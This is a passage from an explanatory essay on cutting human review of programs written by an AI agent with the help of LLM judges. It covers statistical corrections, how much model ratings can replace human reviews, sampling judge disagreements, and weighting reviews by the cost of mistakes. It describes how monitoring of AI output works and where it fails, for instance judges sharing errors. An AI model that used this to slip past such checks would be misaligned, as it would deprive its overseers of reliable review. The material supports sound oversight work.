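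The correction applies to the average, not to individual verdicts. If the programmer would accept about 6,500 of the 10,000 programs, they would reject at least 1,500 of the 8,000 that the judge accepted, but the calculation doesn't show which ones. It also treats the programmer's verdicts as the truth, so a fault that the programmer regularly overlooks won't affect the estimate.

### How many reviews a judge can save

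*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) calculates how many human reviews a study still needs when a model has rated everything. The answer depends on R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the model's ratings predict. With an R² of 0.70, 65 human reviews and 2,000 model ratings are as informative as 200 human reviews. Adding more model ratings hardly helps, because the study still needs at least 200 × (1 − 0.70) = 60 human reviews. With an R² of 0.10, it needs at least 180.

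An R² of 0.70 is hard to reach. The judge in the example above has an R² of about 0.46 even if its only errors are 30 wrong acceptances in 200.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, found that using a model as a judge often doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed. They used a different correction, which estimates how often the judge accepts right and wrong answers, and tested it on multiple-choice questions. Only 6 of 56 pairings of an answering model with a judge needed fewer human labels than having people check random answers. On a second set of questions, which included images, none did. Claude Sonnet 5 judged about 84 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have taken about four times as many human labels as random checks. GPT-5.5 was right about 80 per cent of the time, so a judge could score well by accepting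 nearly everything. The results might differ for programs, but a high agreement rate isn't enough to show that a judge will reduce the human labels needed.

### Which programs to review

The programmer could review programs chosen at random, those on which two simulated judges disagree, or those where a mistake would do the most damage. Suppose two judges examine 1,000 programs and the programmer has time to review 100. The judges disagree about 100 programs, and the system, which follows the first judge, is wrong about 40 of those. The judges agree about the other 900, but both are wrong about 45 of them.

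| How the programmer spends 100 reviews | Wrong verdicts found, if the programmer makes no mistakes | Evidence about the 900 agreed programs |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | about 8 or 9 | about 90 reviews |
| All on disagreements | 40 | none |
| 80 on disagreements, 20 at random from the rest | about 33 | 20 reviews |

A programmer finds errors much faster by reviewing the programs on which the judges disagree. But judges share many of their errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, and a programmer who reviews only disagreements couldn't tell whether there were 45 shared errors or 450. Spending a fifth of the reviews on programs where the judges agree means finding seven fewer errors, but it would at least reveal a disastrous number of shared ones.

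When the aim is only to compare two versions of something, the programmer needs to check only the cases where their outputs differ. If the outputs are the same, both versions are right or both are wrong, so the case can't affect which version is better. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) bases a test for model updates on this fact. A simulated judge can direct the programmer's reviews towards suspicious disagreements, as long as every disagreement keeps some minimum chance of being reviewed. A bad judge then wastes reviews but doesn't invalidate the result.

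The same idea works for estimating an average. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) collect more human labels where a model is uncertain, then correct for the uneven sampling. For example, if a program had a one in ten chance of being reviewed, its result counts ten times. This can be much more precise than uniform sampling, but according to *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025), it can also be much noisier when the model's uncertainty doesn't match where it makes mistakes.

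A simpler method is to group the programs by the judge's stated confidence, have people check a random sample from each group, and weight the results by group size. Choi and colleagues show that this works even if the stated confidence is very inaccurate. With 200 human labels, their typical error in estimating GPT-5.5's accuracy was 2.5 percentage points when larger groups got proportionally more labels, and 4.6 points when every group got the same number.

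None of this takes account of what a mistake costs. Let p be the chance that the simulated programmer has accepted a wrong program, d the chance that the real one would notice the fault, and L the time needed to repair the damage. A review that takes time c is worthwhile if

p × d × L > c

Suppose one program permanently deletes rows from the mailing list and has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, in which case rebuilding the list would take 200 hours. Another program prints a weekly summary and has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, but a mistake takes an hour to fix. If the programmer notices half of all faults, reviewing the deletion program saves an average of 60 minutes of repair work, and reviewing the summary program saves 6. Only the deletion program justifies a 50-minute review, although the simulated programmer is much more likely to be wrong about the summary. Kim likewise suggests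 that relying on a model judge alone may be adequate when little is at stake, but not in fields such as clinical monitoring.

It is hard to estimate p because the simulated programmer's own confidence is a poor guide, and reviews of disagreements or high-stakes programs give error rates only for those groups. Random reviews are therefore also useful for estimating the error rates that the other choices depend on.

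### Dividing a day's reviews

At 50 minutes each, a programmer can do about nine reviews in an eight-hour day, enough to check one in five of 45 programs. If two of the 45 change or delete customer data and the simulated judges disagree about another four, the programmer reviews those six and three chosen at random from the other 39.

Three random reviews a day show very little, but over 20 working days they add up to 60. If the programmer rejects none of the 60, they can be 95 per cent confident of rejecting fewer than about 5 per cent of all the programs that looked safe, provided that the agent and the judges haven't changed during the month. If they reject six, the simulated programmer probably misjudges a tenth of them, and the programmer should review more of these programs or improve the simulation.

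A random review may also raise a question nobody thought to ask. If the programmer opens a function everyone considered safe and sees Omar listed twice because of a plus sign, they can save the three rows and the correct answer as a test for every later version.
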